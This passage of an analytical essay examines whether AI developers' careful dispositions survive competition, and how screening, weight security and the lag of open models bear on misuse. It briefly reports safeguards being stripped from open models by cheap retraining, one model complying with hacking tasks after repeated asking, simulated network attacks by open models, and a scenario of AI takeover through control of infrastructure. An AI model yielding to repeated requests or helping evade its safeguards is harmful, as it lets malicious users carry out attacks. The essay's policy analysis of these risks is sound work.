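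The accord may still help in ways his model does not include. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which gives them more chances to learn whether the others keep their word. But the accord does not require them to publish audit results, so a company could comply fully without giving its rivals any new reason to trust it. Gan adds that the meetings might raise concerns under competition law.

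By early December there was little sign that any of this had slowed development. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November. Release dates are an imperfect guide, because the companies had probably done much of the work on those models before September, and a slowdown in research might not show until 2027. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic delayed them by some weeks, but each company paused because of its own accidents, not because of an agreement with the other.

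### Does competition override character?

The case that competition undermines careful dispositions is strong when only one company is careful. In the race model, a more careful leader changes nothing. In Gan's model, restraint by one laboratory achieves a quarter of the possible gain. Anthropic gave up a promise that its rivals had not matched. Bostrom expected appeals for caution to fail when the risk-taker collects the gains.

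Competition is a much weaker objection when all the leading companies become more careful. Lower enmity on both sides reduces the danger in the race model, and in Gan's model most of the danger disappears if laboratories take each other's losses seriously, even though they still compete. But each company has to change without knowing whether the others will.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treat this as a problem of cooperation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another to do so, gain more when all of them cooperate, and lose less when others don't. It also helps if companies gain less by exploiting others' restraint and have more to lose when nobody cooperates. Several of these factors depend on what companies expect of each other, so the authors recommend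 correcting mistaken beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems and opening more of AI development to oversight.

An example shows how dispositions and agreements could support each other. Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. Each gets 10 if both slow down and 0 if both race. A company that slows down alone gets −5, and one that races while the other slows down gets 12. Racing is the better choice whatever the other company does, so trusting the other to slow down gives neither company a reason to do the same.

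Now suppose that both companies' managers come to care more about safety, and value a joint slowdown at 15 instead of 10. Slowing down becomes the better choice for a company that thinks the other is more than 62.5 per cent likely to do the same. The change in disposition has not yet slowed either company down, but trust can now affect what they choose. If inspectors could also report cheating quickly, so that a company that slowed down alone lost only 1 before it found out, it would need to be just 25 per cent confident. Inspectors would achieve much less without the change in disposition, because racing would still be the better choice at any level of confidence.

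This suggests that careful dispositions help mainly by making companies willing to enter and keep an agreement, although they also reduce the danger directly when rivals share them. The public statements of 2026 are a start, but they are easy to make. A company could show that it meant them by promising to slow down by a definite amount if named rivals did the same, and by letting inspectors see its unreleased models. The company would lose nothing if the rivals refused, and it would need less strength of character to keep this promise than to keep the one that Anthropic dropped.

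## Malicious users, and how long the group of capable developers stays small

A promise to slow down if rivals do the same won't sway someone who wants a catastrophe, because it appeals to a preference for avoiding one. More accurate beliefs about risk would only help that person choose a more effective weapon, and professional norms mean little to someone who doesn't care what colleagues think. Liability also cannot deter someone who expects to die in the attack or never be caught.

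Nielsen recounts that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them educated and some with scientific expertise. After failing in politics in 1990, its leaders set out to start the apocalypse they had been predicting. According to one historian, police raids found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, yet the cult's attacks killed only dozens. The cult was limited mostly by a lack of skill, and Nielsen worries that AI could supply that skill.

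A careful AI company could refuse to help such people, even if it could not talk them out of their plans. It could check its own staff, limit who uses its most dangerous models, and stop outsiders from copying the weights. Bostrom allowed that screening could help while a technology was still hard to use, so the value of screening depends on how long that period lasts.

### Staff, customers and weights

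Biological laboratories have vetted staff for more than twenty years. American law lists certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the anthrax bacterium, as select agents. Before anyone may work with one, the FBI checks their criminal, immigration and terrorism records, and it repeats the check at least every three years. The law bars fugitives, people with serious convictions and users of illegal drugs, among others. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability before granting access, keep reviewing it, and give staff a way to report concerns about themselves or a colleague.

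Bostrom noticed that the rules are uneven between countries and focus on samples instead of knowledge. These checks also mostly look for a record, which someone planning a first crime may not have. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for years at an Army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A panel led by a psychiatrist later found that his medical records would have been enough to bar him from the work if anyone had followed them up.

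Malicious insiders are also so rare that even a good check flags mostly innocent people. Suppose 2,000 people have access and two of them are malicious. A check that catches 80 per cent of malicious people and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others would flag about 100 innocent people and still have a 36 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two malicious ones. Requiring two people for every sensitive task helps more, because a malicious insider with a randomly assigned partner would have about a one in 2,000 chance of being paired with the other.

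AI companies can apply the same rule to anyone who wants to copy a model's weights. They can also slow copying by limiting how fast their servers send out data. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. At one byte per parameter, a secret model of that size would fill 2.8 terabytes. If its servers could send out only one megabyte per second, which is still a great deal of text, a thief would need 32 days to copy it, and someone might notice in that time.

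Screening customers works only if the malicious ones can't get a capable model elsewhere. Tom's Hardware reports an independent test of hacking from start to finish in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1 per cent. Both models declined some tasks, which probably explains most of their low scores. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79 per cent, and a criminal would use it instead, since Xiaomi has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

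Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. People can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

Developers can copy some of a model's abilities even when its weights are secret. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers, which requires only ordinary access to the better model. The Decoder reports that the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. If the accusation is true, keeping the weights secret protected only part of what Anthropic had built.

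### How far behind the open models are

Four estimates from 2026 put the best open model (one with published weights) three to seven months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looks for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score. Epoch AI does much the same with its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. AISI ran its own hacking tests, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers hacking.

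| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, American open models only | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6–7 months |

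The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities. Open models do better on short tasks than on long ones, which require keeping to a plan and recovering from setbacks. The estimates also depend on the date, and one made on the day of a big open release will look short. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open model had appeared.

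Closed models also improve in jumps, which distorts any lag measured in months. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at 8 points on its index. That is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, yet the average lag is only four months. An open model that barely beats GPT-5 counts as equal to the next closed model above it, which came out later, and this understates the lag.

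Other errors may make the lag look too short. Companies may have had equally capable private models earlier, as Raschka points out, and open developers may have tuned their models to well-known public tests. But AISI did not try to get the best performance from the open models, so it may slightly underrate them. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap in hacking had narrowed by the following summer.

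A patient criminal might also be satisfied with a model that is too unreliable for a company to sell. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test by UK AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which Kimi K3 attempted a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average it completed 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models. But it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed six and seven. The simulated network had no defenders, though, and in a real one the failed attempts might raise the alarm.

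### Rare at the frontier, common a year later

Developers need increasing amounts of compute to train a leading model, although the amount needed to match an older one is falling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4 in July 2025, 24 times as many. Six months later, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 after training with an estimated 6 × 10²⁴ operations, just over 1 per cent as many as Grok 4.

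If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for 2 dollars an hour, training Grok 4 would have cost about 700 million dollars and training Kimi K2.5 about 8 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. Epoch AI also marks its estimate for Grok 4 as speculative, and xAI may have spent unusually heavily. GPT-5, which scored a little higher than either model, would have cost about 90 million dollars on the same assumptions, still eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5.

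The price of using a given ability can fall just as quickly. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. On tasks both models solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a home computer matched the frontier within a year.

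Developers who follow the leaders pay less to reach the same ability because chips and training methods improve, because they know the goal is achievable, and perhaps because of distillation. An ability can therefore go from impossible to common in months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives an example from CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking problems. At the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero. Closed models began to solve some problems in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too.

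The group of frontier developers can therefore stay at five for years while the number of organisations able to do a given dangerous thing keeps growing. The number of able organisations matters more for Bostrom's black balls, because a model that can help design a pandemic virus is no safer once better models exist.

### When a lead is long enough

Suppose closed models reach a dangerous ability L months before open models do, and defences against it take M months to build. Malicious users can then exploit the ability for M − L months, or not at all if L is at least M. Careful developers fully protect the world only in the second case.

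In a hypothetical example, L is 6, about the current figure for hacking, M is 9, and each unprotected month brings a 5 per cent chance of a devastating attack.

| When the first open model arrives | Unprotected months | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 9 | 37% |
| After 6 months | 3 | 14% |
| After 7 months, because one developer waits and a second does not | 2 | 10% |
| After 9 months, because all open developers wait | 0 | 0% |

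A six-month lead removes more than half the risk even though L is less than M. Delaying the open release by three more months would remove the rest, but only if every open developer waits. In the third row, the leading open developer waits three months but gains only one month, because a competitor publishes a similar model first.

Defenders need access to a closed model to make use of the lead. If a company keeps a new model secret from them for two months, they start two months late. Theft of the model is worse, because it reduces L to zero for the thief.

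For software, M includes the time it takes users to install a fix. Published fixes can show attackers where the flaws are. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. Biological defences take even longer to reach people. A six-month lead would not have been enough for the first Covid vaccines, which were authorised exceptionally fast, about eleven months after the virus's genome was published. Most people waited longer for a dose.

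Delaying an open model's release hurts defenders, who use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, considers this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Papadatos has the better argument when a model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability. A developer could still give the model to hospitals and software companies during the delay.

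### Does making AI controllable help the wrong people?

Nielsen doubts that careful developers lower the total risk even if they succeed in aligning their models. He thinks the basic danger is the power that very capable AI gives whoever has it, and that an AI going out of control is only one form of that danger. Deep knowledge of nature has harmful uses as well as good ones. Quantum mechanics, for instance, contributed to both modern medicine and nuclear weapons.

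Safeguards require people to agree, and keep agreeing, on what an AI should refuse to reveal, whereas "understand the world as well as possible" is a clear goal that anyone can build towards. Safeguards are also cheap to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents. Alignment also makes AI easier to sell, which brings in money and speeds up development. Alignment researchers might therefore prevent one kind of disaster but shorten the time until anyone can cause a different kind.

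Whether the added risk from malicious use outweighs the benefit of alignment research depends on how much faster development becomes. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI and an independent 10 per cent chance from malicious use, for a total of 28 per cent. If alignment research halves the first risk, the total falls to 19 per cent. Faster development would then have to double the risk from malicious use, to 20 per cent, to bring the total back to 28 per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, but Nielsen needs a large effect to show that alignment does no good overall.

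One reader of Nielsen's essay thinks an aligned AI could refuse to develop technologies that institutions cannot keep up with, since people have often seen such dangers early. Nielsen himself describes biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might not recognise. Relying on refusal works for models that their developers control but fails for open models without safeguards. The same reader points out that AI systems could take over without any new weapon if people had already given them control of robots and infrastructure. Alignment would address that danger directly, so it isn't merely a distraction from the misuse problem.

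Another reader argues that ordinary defences work only temporarily, and that an aligned superintelligence could protect people permanently. One commenter adds that such an AI would have to dissolve existing human institutions, which is a lot to ask of people worried about misuse. Another replies that people could instruct the AI to preserve those institutions.

Nielsen's objection applies most strongly to research that mainly makes a product easier to sell. It hardly applies to delaying a launch, refusing dangerous requests or keeping a model's weights secret, because these measures slow the spread of dangerous abilities. A developer persuaded by Nielsen would have reason to put more effort into them and into helping defenders.

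### Developers whom these pressures barely reach

State programmes can escape almost every pressure that private companies face. Courts often cannot hear claims against a government without its consent, and staff who know classified secrets cannot publish an open letter about them. After the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, it secretly expanded its own programme to employ tens of thousands of people. Nielsen expects militaries to reject AI that withholds dangerous knowledge. But a government has as much reason as a company to fear an AI it cannot control, so more accurate beliefs about that risk could still make the government careful. Those beliefs would do much less to deter it from weapons that it wanted and could control.

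Companies under other legal systems are easier to reach, although American lawsuits and Californian whistleblower laws have little effect on a developer in Beijing. In November 2025 CAISI noted that an increasing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open frontier. Evidence about how careful they are is thin and mostly discouraging. DeepSeek failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, and AISI found its tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model refused a few tasks but complied after being asked again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either.

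Moonshot took more care with its next model. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before publishing the weights. The model scored 81 per cent on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5 for a similar version trained without the precautions. If the figures are right, Moonshot sacrificed real ability, but nobody outside the company has verified them, and the new model still did better than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Under that promise, the company could still publish a model as soon as any closed model could do the same things, which would reduce L to zero.

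In October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules covered published weights, they could restrain Chinese developers far more than foreign criticism does. Western governments have a similar gap. The White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk apparently leave out open models, The Next Web reports, and Amazon published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. A single open release from any country is enough to make an ability available to everyone, just as one careless developer among five can keep the total risk high.

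Anonymous groups have no reputation to lose and no known assets for a court to seize. For now they can't afford to train a frontier model, so they depend on what identifiable companies publish or fail to protect, and those companies can still refuse them. This dependence will not last for any given level of ability. If the cost of training a model at Kimi K2.5's level fell tenfold each year, it would drop from 8 million dollars to 80,000 in two years. A small group could then train such a model itself, and no company could prevent that by refusing access to its own models.
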